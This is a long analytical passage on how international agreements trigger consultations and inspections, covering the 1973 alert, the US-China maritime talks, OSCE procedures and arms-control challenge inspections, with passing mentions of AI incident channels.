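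Nixon did not explain the alert until 27 October. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, he presented it as a response to Brezhnev's letter of 24 October, whose words he called serious. But he misquoted the letter, writing "act promptly" where Brezhnev had written "act jointly", and so left out the offer of joint action to which the threat was attached.

### What the 1973 agreement contributed

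Accounts of the crisis differ on whether the alert was needed. The Nixon Foundation, which has an obvious interest in Nixon's reputation, says the alert shocked the Soviets and got the best response Washington could have wanted. The historian Sergei Radchenko, drawing on newly declassified documents, argues in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018) that the near-clash was a case of bad crisis management rather than a Soviet attempt to subvert American influence. Brezhnev's mild reply fits both accounts, since he may have backed down or may never have meant to send an army.

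There is little evidence that Article IV made much difference in either case. The hotline and the ambassador's access to Kissinger predated the agreement, and both governments had strong reasons of their own to use them. Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, later dismissed it as achieving little that was positive. At most, it gave Nixon an agreed text to cite against a Soviet intervention, but it is impossible to know whether this affected Brezhnev's decision.

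October 1973 is also a poor test of whether rivals need a unilateral trigger, because neither side refused to talk, and they exchanged letters throughout the crisis. Their actions between letters were the problem. Kissinger gave Israel extra time, Brezhnev threatened to act alone, and Washington issued an alert without first asking him what he intended. A better rule about who may start talks would have prevented none of this. A promise to explain any change in military readiness within an hour might have helped a little, although the alert was meant to shock.

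America's allies had even less influence on its decisions than the Soviet Union did. According to the National Security Archive, the Nixon administration hardly consulted NATO's European members before making decisions during the war. Any of them could have requested consultation under Article 4, but none did.

### How the 1998 maritime agreement convenes meetings

American ships and aircraft often collect intelligence near China's coast, and Chinese forces often follow them. The dispute is partly legal. The United States considers such operations lawful in China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where China controls fishing and other resources, but China objects to them there. Washington saw the 1998 accord, which officials usually call the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, partly as a way to resolve this difference, according to UNCLOS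 Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*.

The annual meetings last two or three days, and the two countries take turns as host. Neither has to accuse the other to get a meeting, because the next one is already due. For two governments that worry about appearances, this is an advantage over a trigger that depends on a complaint. The annual meeting still isn't automatic, because the parties must agree on the agenda by consensus, and a dispute over one item can delay the whole meeting. The working groups can discuss only subjects that both delegations approve.

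An emergency would call for a special meeting, which the agreement allows only if both parties agree to it. A defence attaché can propose one the same day, but the other ministry can decline or haggle over the date. The text sets no time limit and does not require a ministry to explain a refusal.

Other provisions make it easy for either side to skip meetings. Each side's duty to take part depends on its internal funding procedures, and a party that "cannot participate" must give written notice. The notice rule was presumably meant for budget and scheduling problems, but the article doesn't require the party to give a reason. Either side can end the agreement with three months' notice. The agreement has no procedure for suspending meetings, and the parties settle disagreements about its meaning by consulting each other, which is unlikely to help if they disagree about whether to consult.

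Article IV of the agreement sensibly addresses the fear of public accusation. The parties keep the details of their talks confidential and can share only a summary that both have approved.

### The 2001 collision

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

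The 1998 agreement was meant for accidents like this one, but it was little help in the first days. American officials complained that they could not get their Chinese counterparts to answer the telephone in the first hours. The two governments negotiated the crew's release through the US ambassador and the Chinese foreign ministry. In the letter that ended the standoff, the United States set a date for a separate meeting on the causes of the collision and noted that China intended to raise the issue of surveillance flights there. The two governments held a special meeting under the maritime agreement on Guam in September, more than five months after the collision.

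China held the evidence throughout. It had the aircraft and, for eleven days, the crew, so the United States needed Chinese cooperation even to learn what condition they were in. Delay therefore harmed the United States more than China, and a trigger that required both governments' consent favored the side that could more easily wait.

Regular meetings continued after the episode. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) reports that one ended in Shanghai on 12 April 2002 and that the American side called the atmosphere professional and cooperative. This was only the third annual meeting, more than four years after the two ministries signed the agreement.

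### The suspension of 2022 and the balloon of 2023

China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. No collision or dispute at sea had prompted the decision. China also called off talks between regional commanders and the two countries' regular defence policy talks.

China stopped holding the meetings required by the maritime agreement without giving notice to end it, and the text offered the United States no remedy. Nghien Cuu Bien Dong reports that some critics regard the agreement as a non-binding framework that either side can cancel or modify when politics changes. This view is legally debatable, since the text mentions an "obligation" to engage in consultations, but it describes well how the agreement works in practice.

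The meetings were still suspended when a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023. American officials said it was spying, while China said it was a civilian weather research airship that the wind had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked the same day for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. The two defence ministries already had the equipment for such a call, having agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008.

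The maritime agreement would not have obliged Wei to take the call, even if it had been fully working. It covers the activities of maritime and air forces at sea, which would not readily include a balloon over Montana. Even if it had applied, a special meeting would have needed both sides' consent.

### China's reasons and the American reply

China's defence ministry explained the refusal a few days later, calling the shooting irresponsible and saying that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for the two militaries to talk. The reasoning behind the 2022 suspension was similar. Beijing regarded Pelosi's visit as a provocation, and if the usual meetings had continued, Washington might have concluded that it could do the same again without consequences.

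China also objects to talks about encounters near its coast because rules for handling close surveillance safely might imply that the surveillance is acceptable, and China wants it to stop. Defence minister Li Shangfu told a security conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to keep away from China's waters and airspace. According to American accounts, Chinese officials have compared crisis agreements to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver.

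The United States replies that governments need crisis contact most when relations are worst, so neither side should make it a reward for good behaviour. Austin argued at the same conference that dialogue was a necessity. A pilot's mistake can start a fight whether or not the flight was legal, and ministers who speak early can at least learn that it was a mistake.

The Chinese argument about incentives has some force. If a safety agreement makes risky operations less dangerous, the state that runs more of them gains more from it. But this is a much stronger argument against routine meetings than against an emergency call. Once two aircraft have collided, refusing to talk cannot prevent the flight, and it adds to the danger for both sides. An agreement could address China's worry about legitimising surveillance fairly simply, with a sentence stating that taking part does not affect either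 side's legal position.

Washington, too, clearly treated some meetings as conditional on conduct. The day before it shot the balloon down, it postponed a planned visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. It still offered a call between defence ministers, in keeping with its own rule about crisis contact.

### The meetings resume

President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to restore military talks, and the maritime meetings resumed in April 2024 after a break of about twenty months. The two militaries have met twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

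A working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026. Another working group session and the annual meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two sides reviewed how they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. A separate group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper.

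The timing of the meetings shows how closely they follow politics. The Shanghai talks coincided with a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump in Shenzhen, and the Chinese navy said the talks were meant to implement the two leaders' consensus. The US Indo-Pacific Command described them more narrowly, as discussions between operators about reducing unsafe incidents. Suspending the talks is a natural way to show displeasure if they are part of the leaders' relationship, but it makes little sense if they are a safety measure, because the risk of incidents continues during a political dispute.

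Some Chinese commentators also see practical value in the meetings. Song Zhongping, a military affairs expert, told Global Times that unintended incidents could have wider security implications and that the two sides needed to refine their rules regularly. The meetings have now continued for two and a half years, but relations have been improving during that time, so it is still untested whether they would continue after another visit like Pelosi's.

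### A line that exists and a duty to answer it

In October 1973 Nixon answered a hotline message in 34 minutes, and in February 2023 China declined a call even though the equipment for it already existed. The difference came from whether each government wanted to reply, not from better technology. Neither agreement on the line itself required an answer.

Governments can easily agree to install an emergency line because doing so commits neither side to much. They tend to announce the line as though they had promised to use it, but a duty to answer is harder to agree on because each government would have to give up silence as a way of showing anger or gaining time. This applies to both a telephone link between defence ministers and the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026.

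A state can also answer in several ways. A duty officer can confirm that a message has arrived, a ministry can reply to the question in it, or a minister can agree to talk. China objects mainly to talks between ministers, because they make relations look normal. Its objections apply much less to a short factual reply from an officer with no public profile.

A treaty could therefore require each side to acknowledge a message within an hour and to reply, or refuse with reasons, within a day, while a call between ministers would still need both sides' consent. In February 2023 China could have met those terms without letting Wei speak to Austin. China did eventually give a reason for refusing, but with a deadline it would have done so sooner. If it had also been required to reply to the question, the Chinese military might have given Washington an official account of the balloon.

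## The OSCE procedures: one state asks, a set number of states can convene

Since 1990, a rule has obliged members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to answer each other's questions by a deadline, which the American agreements with Moscow and Beijing did not require. The OSCE's 57 participating states include the United States, Russia, Ukraine and every member of NATO, so allies and rivals attend the same meetings. The OSCE normally decides by consensus, so a state can block a decision about its own conduct.

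Three OSCE procedures let one state, or a small group of states, start consultations without the accused state's agreement. They are political commitments, not treaty obligations.

### Why a consensus body made exceptions

The OSCE began as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a series of Cold War meetings without permanent institutions. Its members kept their first institutions small to avoid a large bureaucracy, then found they had no means of dealing with the conflicts breaking out in eastern Europe. *Coping with Uncertainty* (Dunay 2001) describes the new procedures for calling meetings as a bridge between the old conferences and a proper organisation. If calling a meeting had required consensus, the state that caused a crisis could have blocked discussion of it.

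Both superpowers initially had doubts about an emergency procedure. The United States thought it could handle major disputes bilaterally, and the Soviet Union, which faced independence movements at home, did not want outsiders intervening. The United States dropped its opposition after Soviet forces shot demonstrators in Vilnius in January 1991. The Soviet delegation still wanted to raise the number of states needed to call a meeting from twelve to thirteen, so that the twelve members of the European Community could not call one alone. The final rule requires twelve supporters besides the requesting state, thirteen in all. Dunay thinks the extra state made no practical difference, since a request backed by twelve democracies would easily have attracted another supporter.

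The three procedures have different thresholds:

| Procedure | Step | Who can start it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Request for an explanation | One state | Reply within 48 hours |
| Vienna Document | Meeting with the other state | The state that asked | Within 48 hours |
| Vienna Document | Meeting of all participating states | Either of the two states | Within 48 hours |
| Berlin mechanism | Request for clarification | One state | Reply within 48 hours |
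| Berlin mechanism | Emergency meeting | A state involved, with 12 supporters | 48 hours to find support, then two to three days' notice |
| Moscow mechanism | Experts by invitation | The host state, which another state may ask to invite them | Ten days to act on such a request |
| Moscow mechanism | Experts without consent, if the host refuses or the problem persists | One state, with 5 supporters | Report two weeks after the last expert's appointment |
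| Moscow mechanism | Experts without consent, for a particularly serious threat | One state, with 9 supporters | Report two weeks after the last expert's appointment |

### One state's question: the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a set of rules on military openness that the participating states last updated in 2011. Paragraph 16, reprinted in the OSCE's compendium of its procedures (OSCE 2011), applies when a state's forces carry out unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activity away from their normal peacetime locations and another state has a security concern about it.

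The state that receives a request must answer the questions and supply any other information that would explain the activity. Every other participating state gets a copy of the request and the reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can ask for a meeting, and either side can bring in other interested states. The country chairing the OSCE that year presides over the meeting. If the two governments can't agree on a venue, they meet at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna, so neither can stall by arguing about the location.

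Either government can then take the matter to all participating states, whose representatives assess the situation and may recommend halting the activity. A government that moves promptly can reach this meeting about six days after its first question.

Paragraph 16 does not specify who decides whether an activity is unusual, a weakness that later caused problems for Ukraine's requests.

The Vienna Document also covers hazardous military incidents, which are closer to accidents. The state whose forces are involved should quickly inform the others. An affected state can ask for clarification and should receive a prompt reply, though the text sets no deadline in hours. The records differ on whether any state has used this provision. OSCE (2004) lists a request by Portugal in January 1992, on behalf of the European Community, after a helicopter carrying the Community's monitors was downed over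 Yugoslavia. The 2011 compendium lists no documented uses.

### Twelve supporters: the Berlin mechanism

Foreign ministers adopted the Berlin mechanism in June 1991 for serious emergencies of almost any kind. Delegates had in mind ethnic tension, a wave of refugees or a disaster like Chernobyl, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Helsinki Process Gains Momentum*.

A denial is less likely to obstruct the procedure in the Berlin text, printed in the CSCE's *First Meeting of the Council* (1991), than the one in the Vienna Document. A state may seek clarification if it "concludes" that an emergency is developing, so the requesting state itself judges whether the clause applies. Once twelve other states support a meeting, no state can delay or prevent it by disputing the facts or the reasons for the request.

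The procedure also includes limits meant to prevent harassment. A state must explain why the matter is urgent, and it cannot make a second request on the same subject before the next regular session. The emergency meeting lasts no more than two days unless the participants agree otherwise, and it has one agenda item, which nobody can amend. Any conclusions still require consensus, so an accused state can block them even though it cannot block the meeting.

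States soon used both procedures in response to the crisis in Yugoslavia. On 27 June 1991, as the federal army moved against Slovenia's attempt to secede, Austria and Italy asked Yugoslavia for an explanation under the Vienna Document. Yugoslavia replied, and Austria then obtained a meeting. On 28 June, just over a week after ministers had approved the Berlin mechanism, Luxembourg used it to seek clarification. The emergency meeting opened on 3 July and offered to send a mission to help mediate. Four more emergency meetings were held by November.

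Hungary chose a gentler approach in August, after Yugoslav aircraft had repeatedly entered its airspace. It met Yugoslavia bilaterally, agreed on a joint report and kept open the option of a larger meeting.

Yugoslavia answered its neighbours' questions, but the war continued. Dunay argues that the designers assumed no government would start a conflict out of lasting and deliberate malice. They therefore relied on publicity and recommendations, which can correct a misunderstanding but do little to stop leaders who already intend to fight.

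### How easily states find supporters

The Berlin threshold did not prevent meetings on the wars of the early 1990s. Austria found 18 supporters for a meeting on Bosnia in May 1992, and Azerbaijan found 17 in April 1993 for a meeting on Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory it was fighting over with Armenia. The Nagorno-Karabakh case overran the deadlines, however. Armenia took about two weeks to provide its clarifications, and Azerbaijan waited 20 days from its first request to the meeting.

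Hungary did not get a meeting about Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube for a hydroelectric plant at Gabčíkovo. The OSCE's 2004 summary says that Hungary failed to win the support of twelve states. Dunay says that Hungary apparently had the support, but that its major partners pressed it to take the dispute elsewhere, such as to the International Court of Justice. In both accounts, the positions of other states seem to have mattered more than the diversion itself.

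Russia faced a similar problem in April 1999, when it used the Berlin mechanism to question all 19 NATO members about their bombing of Yugoslavia. They replied two days later, and Russia did not ask for a meeting. Dunay doubts that Russia could have found twelve supporters, but does not think this was why it stopped, since it had already made its point in public.

These cases support the worry that a threshold trigger favours states with many allies. NATO has far more than thirteen members, so they can convene a meeting without outside support, while Russia would need the support of states beyond its few allies.

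According to the OSCE's *Mechanisms and procedures*, states invoked the Berlin mechanism five times between 1991 and 1999. The mechanism has become less necessary because the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular political body, now meets often and can take up an emergency without it.

### Ukraine's requests in 2014, 2021 and 2022

Ukraine used the Vienna Document against Russia, a stronger neighbour that later attacked it. In 2014 Russia gave no detailed information about its forces near the border and refused to attend meetings, according to an American statement quoted in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*.

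Ukraine tried again in April 2021, when Russian troops were once more gathering nearby. Russia denied any unusual activity and boycotted the consultation, according to the Ukrainian foreign ministry's account in Suspilne's *Russia refused to explain the increase in its troops*. Russia does seem to have taken part in the meeting of all states on 14 April, since the OSCE's *Journal of the 81st Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* lists a Russian statement. EU members prepared recommendations for that meeting, but Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles* reported that Ukraine's envoy later complained Moscow had never followed them.

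The third attempt began on 11 February 2022, when Ukraine asked Russia to explain its build-up along the border and in occupied Crimea. Russia replied eight hours after the deadline and did not address the substance of the request, according to the British foreign ministry's *Foreign Secretary statement on Russia's failure to turn up*. Ukraine had already asked for a meeting, which took place on 15 February. Ukraine counted 44 participating states there, but Russia did not attend.

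Two days later, Russia attended the Permanent Council's regular weekly meeting, where its delegate said that an "imminent invasion" was a myth and that the latest predicted date, 16 February, had passed without one (OSCE, *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council*, 2022). On 18 February, Russia again stayed away from a meeting for all the participating states, held at Ukraine's request. It was therefore willing to speak in Vienna, but not at a meeting where other states treated it as a suspect. Russia invaded on 24 February.

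Belarus, by contrast, attended a meeting that Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had called under the same procedure for 14 February. Its delegation declared that its presence did not mean it accepted the use of the mechanism against Belarus (Belarusian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the delegation of Belarus*, 2022). A government that worries about legitimising an accusation can therefore take part and state its objection.

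### Russia's case for staying away

Russia argued that Ukraine had no grounds for a request because Russian troops were holding routine, scheduled exercises, according to TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*. The Russian foreign ministry accused Ukraine of abusing the Vienna Document to distract attention from Ukrainian forces near Donbas, the region in eastern Ukraine that Russian-backed separatists partly controlled. The ministry also opposed making any decisions at the meetings, according to Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*. In Interfax's *Russia not to take part in OSCE consultations requested by Ukraine*, deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko warned against "political games" with security procedures.

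The argument about grounds has some basis in the text, because paragraph 16 covers only unusual and unscheduled activity. But if the accused state can decide for itself whether its activity qualifies, as France tried to do over Lake Lanoux, the procedure works only against governments that admit their activity is unusual. The Vienna Document could have dealt with this by copying the Berlin rule that a dispute over the facts cannot delay a meeting.

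Ukraine had political aims. It told the meeting of 18 February that the discussion should lead to action in Brussels and other capitals that would push Russia to withdraw. Its request could be useful for publicity and still be sincere, and the invasion six days later showed that its concern was justified.

Canada's delegation replied that Russia willingly used the Vienna Document to inspect other countries' forces but obstructed requests about its own (journal of the 18 February meeting, OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum*, 2022). Russia had also used the procedure it now rejected. On 30 May 2008 it made two requests to Georgia, one about drone flights over the breakaway region of Abkhazia and one about alleged ceasefire violations. Both countries answered each other's questions that spring and attended the meetings, but they were at war by August.

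Western governments had been careless about the rules too. In 1999, Belarus questioned seven states about the bombing of Yugoslavia. Britain, Italy and Macedonia replied after the 48-hour deadline, and Bosnia and Herzegovina did not reply, according to Dunay. These lapses do not excuse Russia, but they make it easier for Russia to claim that states enforce the procedure selectively.

### What a meeting can do without the accused

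At the meetings on Ukraine, states put detailed claims on record. On 18 February the Ukrainian delegation estimated that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near the border and in Crimea, along with more than 1,800 tanks. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022) estimated 169,000 to 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Governments with weaker intelligence services could compare the estimates and question the countries that had made them.

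The deadlines, which the US–China maritime agreement lacks, also made Russia's refusal easy to see. Ukraine could show that Russia had answered late and then not attended, and it could proceed to a meeting of all states within a week without Russia's consent. This probably helped Ukraine persuade governments that still doubted the danger, but the added effect may have been small because American officials were already sharing their warnings widely.

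A meeting could not give anyone access to the Russian camps, because Paragraph 16 contains no right to enter them. The Vienna Document lets each state decide whether to invite visitors to dispel concerns, and according to the OSCE, no state had used this procedure by 2011. The document has separate rules on inspections, but a consultation does not by itself lead to one. Russia also opposed any decisions, which the OSCE makes by consensus. Ukraine asked Russia to withdraw its troops and disclose their numbers and locations, but the meeting could not make Russia comply.

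### Experts without consent: the Moscow mechanism

The Moscow mechanism, adopted in October 1991, can produce an independent report even if the accused state objects. It covers what the OSCE calls the human dimension, chiefly human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Ordinarily, a state first raises its complaint with the other government and then asks it to invite a mission of experts. If the government has not arranged a mission within ten days, or the mission fails to resolve the problem, the complaining state can send up to three rapporteurs (experts who investigate and report) with the support of five other states. If the threat is particularly serious, a state with the support of nine others can send rapporteurs without taking these steps first.

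The complaining states pick one rapporteur from a standing list. The state under examination may appoint another within six days, and the two rapporteurs then choose a third. This gives that state a reason to cooperate, since it can influence who writes the report but can't prevent the report by doing nothing. The state has two weeks to comment on the findings. The states that requested the mission pay for it.

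On paper, the host must let the rapporteurs enter the country, travel freely and meet whomever they want. In practice, governments have simply kept them out:

- In 1993 the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia denied visas to a mission sent by the CSCE's senior officials, who had used a separate power to create it. The mission could not do its work.
- In 2002 ten states invoked the mechanism over Turkmenistan's investigation of an attack on its president. Turkmenistan appointed nobody, and the rapporteur worked from Vienna and Warsaw.
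- In 2011 fourteen states invoked it over Belarus's response to post-election protests. Belarus rejected the procedure and did not accept the rapporteur, who interviewed people in five other cities.

The last two missions still produced reports, which the Permanent Council discussed. A threshold trigger is much more useful when it starts an investigation that outsiders can finish without the host's cooperation.

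States used the mechanism again after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022, 45 of them invoked it, and in April three experts reported clear patterns of Russian forces violating the laws of war. Ukraine had supported the request and agreed to the mission, but Russia, whose conduct the experts were mainly examining, did not cooperate. To examine repression inside Russia, 38 states used the procedure for serious threats in July. Russia did not appoint a second rapporteur, so the legal scholar Angelika Nussberger worked alone and reported in September without visiting the country. Later missions looked at other abuses in the war, including the removal of Ukrainian children to Russia.

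Human rights investigators can work without entering a country because victims flee, lawyers keep records and journalists take photographs. But they miss evidence from prisons and official files, and they cannot easily test the government's account. Investigating from outside would work less well for a problem that leaves few witnesses outside the country.

### Voluntary consultations on cyber incidents

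The OSCE's closest precedent for software incidents is much weaker than its rules on troops. In 2013 its participating states began adopting voluntary measures to reduce the risk of conflict over cyber incidents, and Decision 1202 of March 2016 brought the total to 16. One measure provides for consultations when a cyber incident could cause misunderstanding or political or military tension. States also nominate contact points, so officials dealing with an attack know whom to call in another country.

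A state may ask for a consultation on its own, but the other state can decline, so in practice both must agree. The measure sets no 48-hour deadline for a reply, and no number of supporting states can convene a meeting over the other state's objection. A government whose hospitals were attacked could ask the state of origin for help but would have no right to an answer.

There is little public evidence that states have used these consultations in a real dispute. The OSCE's overview gives the number of times the Berlin mechanism has been used but mentions no use of the cyber measures. Governments have good reasons not to disclose a breach of their networks, so they may have consulted privately, and the lack of a public record does not prove that the measure has failed.

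The participating states already had more than two decades' experience of the Vienna Document when they chose a voluntary approach to cyber incidents. One likely reason is that explaining a cyber operation might require a government to reveal a capability nobody else knew about. Explaining a column of tanks gives away relatively little, because satellites can photograph it.

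## Suspected weapons programmes: clarification and inspection under the chemical, biological and test-ban treaties

Satellites can't reliably tell a nerve agent workshop from a pesticide plant, so a government that suspects a secret weapons programme needs more than a meeting where the accused state gives its own account. Three treaties deal with such suspicions: the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

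Under all three treaties, one party can raise a suspicion without the accused state's consent. If the accused state's explanation is unconvincing, the next step depends on the treaty. Under the chemical convention, one suspicious state can trigger an inspection, and only an overwhelming vote against it can stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection requires a council vote in favour. The biological convention has no inspectors, so the suspicious state gets a meeting instead of an inspection.

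| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for answering another party's question | 10 days | 48 hours | None in days |
| Next step | Challenge inspection | On-site inspection | Consultative meeting |
| Who can request it | Any party | Any party | Any party |
| Who can block it | Three-quarters of the council, within 12 hours | The council, unless 30 of its 51 members approve within 96 hours | Nobody |
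| What the accused state owes | Access, with protection for unrelated secrets | Access, with protection for unrelated secrets | Cooperation with the meeting |
| Penalty for an abusive request | Possibly the cost of the inspection | Costs, and loss of some treaty rights for a time | None |
| In force | Yes | No | Yes |

### A question with a ten-day deadline

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party question another about anything that it "believes" casts doubt on compliance. Under this part of the article, a party can therefore act alone and decide for itself whether there is reason for doubt. The other state must reply as soon as possible, and within ten days, with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how the information does so.

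A state that fails to resolve its doubts can turn to the Executive Council, the 41-member governing body of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. The council has 24 hours to pass the question to the accused state, which has ten days to answer, and the council then has 24 hours to forward the answer. If the asking state finds the answer inadequate, it can demand more, and the council may ask the OPCW's director-general to appoint experts to study the available information. The asking state can then request a special session of the council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or the matter is urgent, that state can also request a special session of all the parties.

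The accused state cannot veto these steps, but it can make them fairly useless by answering badly. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent of the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed. In October 2021, 45 states questioned Russia about the case under Article IX. Russia responded with questions to several of them, including Germany, where doctors had treated Navalny. The 45 states said Russia had not answered their questions.

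Like every party, Russia was entitled to ask questions. But counter-questions hardly meet the convention's standard for a reply, and nobody is responsible for ruling quickly on whether a reply is adequate. The 45 states could only escalate. Any one of them could have requested a challenge inspection, but none did.

### An inspection that goes ahead unless the council stops it

A party that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, which is an on-site inspection at short notice. It can cover any facility or location under the other state's control, declared to the OPCW or not. The requesting state applies to the Executive Council and the director-general, who checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection at once.

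The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Under this red-light rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Eleven members can therefore ensure that an inspection goes ahead by abstaining or staying away, which lets governments avoid taking sides in public. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

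The council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. It is not supposed to stop one just because most members think the accused state is innocent, since the inspection is meant to determine whether it is.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of its verification annex, sets a timetable for what follows:

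1. The accused state learns the exact site at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its point of entry.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival.
4. If the two sides disagree about where that edge lies, they can negotiate for up to 72 more hours.
5. The inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of arriving in the country.
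6. They may stay for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

A host state that uses all the time allowed can keep the inspectors outside the site for four and a half days after they land, or at least five days after it learned where they were going, which gives it time to clean up. While they wait, the inspectors can monitor the exits and take air and soil samples around the perimeter, but they may not search people leaving on foot or in private cars. The host could easily remove a box of papers that way, but it would be difficult to remove a production line.

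### What the inspected state may cover up

A host may have secrets at the site that are unrelated to chemical weapons. Under the convention's managed access rules, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see and do. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It can also make the inspectors select a certain number of buildings at random and, in exceptional cases, allow only individual inspectors into some areas.

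A host that restricts access in any of these ways must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object or room is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a shroud, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It has a right to protect national security, but may not use that right to conceal a violation.

Suppose a military plant makes a secret coating for aircraft, and a neighbouring state suspects that it also makes nerve agent. Under managed access, the plant's managers could cover the coating machinery and let inspectors test the pipes for traces of nerve agent. The neighbour would get an answer without learning the coating's formula. Managed access works best when a violation leaves physical traces that inspectors can separate from legitimate secrets. Separating the two would be harder with an AI system whose secret code is also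 the evidence inspectors need.

Managed access answers much of the sovereignty objection. A government that signs the convention gives up the right to refuse an inspection but keeps considerable control over what the inspectors see. That control also weakens verification, because no official at the site can overrule a host that restricts access too much. The inspectors can report how much access and cooperation they got, and the Executive Council then reviews the report. A government with something serious to hide might well accept criticism for failing to cooperate if that kept the inspectors from finding a weapon.

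The convention also limits the requesting state's role. No citizen of either state may serve on the inspection team. The requesting state may ask to send an observer. The host should normally accept the observer but can refuse, and the final report must then record the refusal.

### An inspection that needs thirty votes

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its executive council therefore doesn't exist yet, and nobody can request an inspection under the treaty.

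Under Article IV of the test-ban treaty, a state must answer another party's request for clarification within 48 hours, compared with ten days under the chemical convention. The same 48-hour deadline applies if the request goes through the council, where the other time limits match those of the chemical convention.

Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026) notes that any party can request an on-site inspection. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote in favour within 96 hours; otherwise, preparations stop. Under this green-light rule, abstentions count in favour of the accused state, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining.

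The distribution of seats makes 30 votes hard to get. North America and Western Europe share ten seats, and Eastern Europe has seven. An accuser that won over every member from those regions would still need 13 votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. One alliance therefore cannot force an inspection on its own, but a well-connected state could keep inspectors out by persuading enough members to stay neutral.

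The green-light rule lets the council consider some evidence before it decides. A request must rest on readings from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information a state has lawfully gathered, or both. The director-general also asks the accused state for an explanation, due within 72 hours, before the council votes. Under the chemical convention, the council has only 12 hours and can do little more than reject absurd requests.

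Once the inspectors are at work, the treaty switches to a red-light rule, under which the inspection continues unless a majority of all council members votes to end it. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and the council then has 72 hours to stop the work. Drilling or extending the inspection beyond 60 days requires the council's approval again. This arrangement puts the main political barrier at the start and makes it difficult for the accused state's friends to cut the inspection short.

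Inspectors under the test-ban treaty should reach the country within six days of the request. A chemical weapons team can arrive much sooner and with less warning to the host. This is probably partly because an underground nuclear explosion leaves evidence that nobody can remove overnight, including a cavity and radioactive material.

A green-light rule, under which an inspection needs a vote in favour to go ahead, suits a treaty with good sensors better than one without them. If instruments around the world have recorded a suspicious tremor, the accusing state can show the recordings to undecided members. It would be much harder to persuade them with an informant's word, which would not be a sufficient basis for a request under the test-ban treaty.

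### The biological convention's consultative meeting

Article V of the BWC obliges the parties to consult and cooperate in solving any problems with the treaty. The drafters took the article from a 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed but left out its provisions on verification, according to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. In 1972 the arms control lawyer Jozef Goldblat called direct consultation "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations" and thought it would not work between countries at war or unwilling to cooperate.

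Goldblat's criticism leaves out rivals who distrust each other but both want to avoid a conflict, and consultation could probably help them most. But the criticism is fairly accurate about the two disputes in which states have used the procedure.

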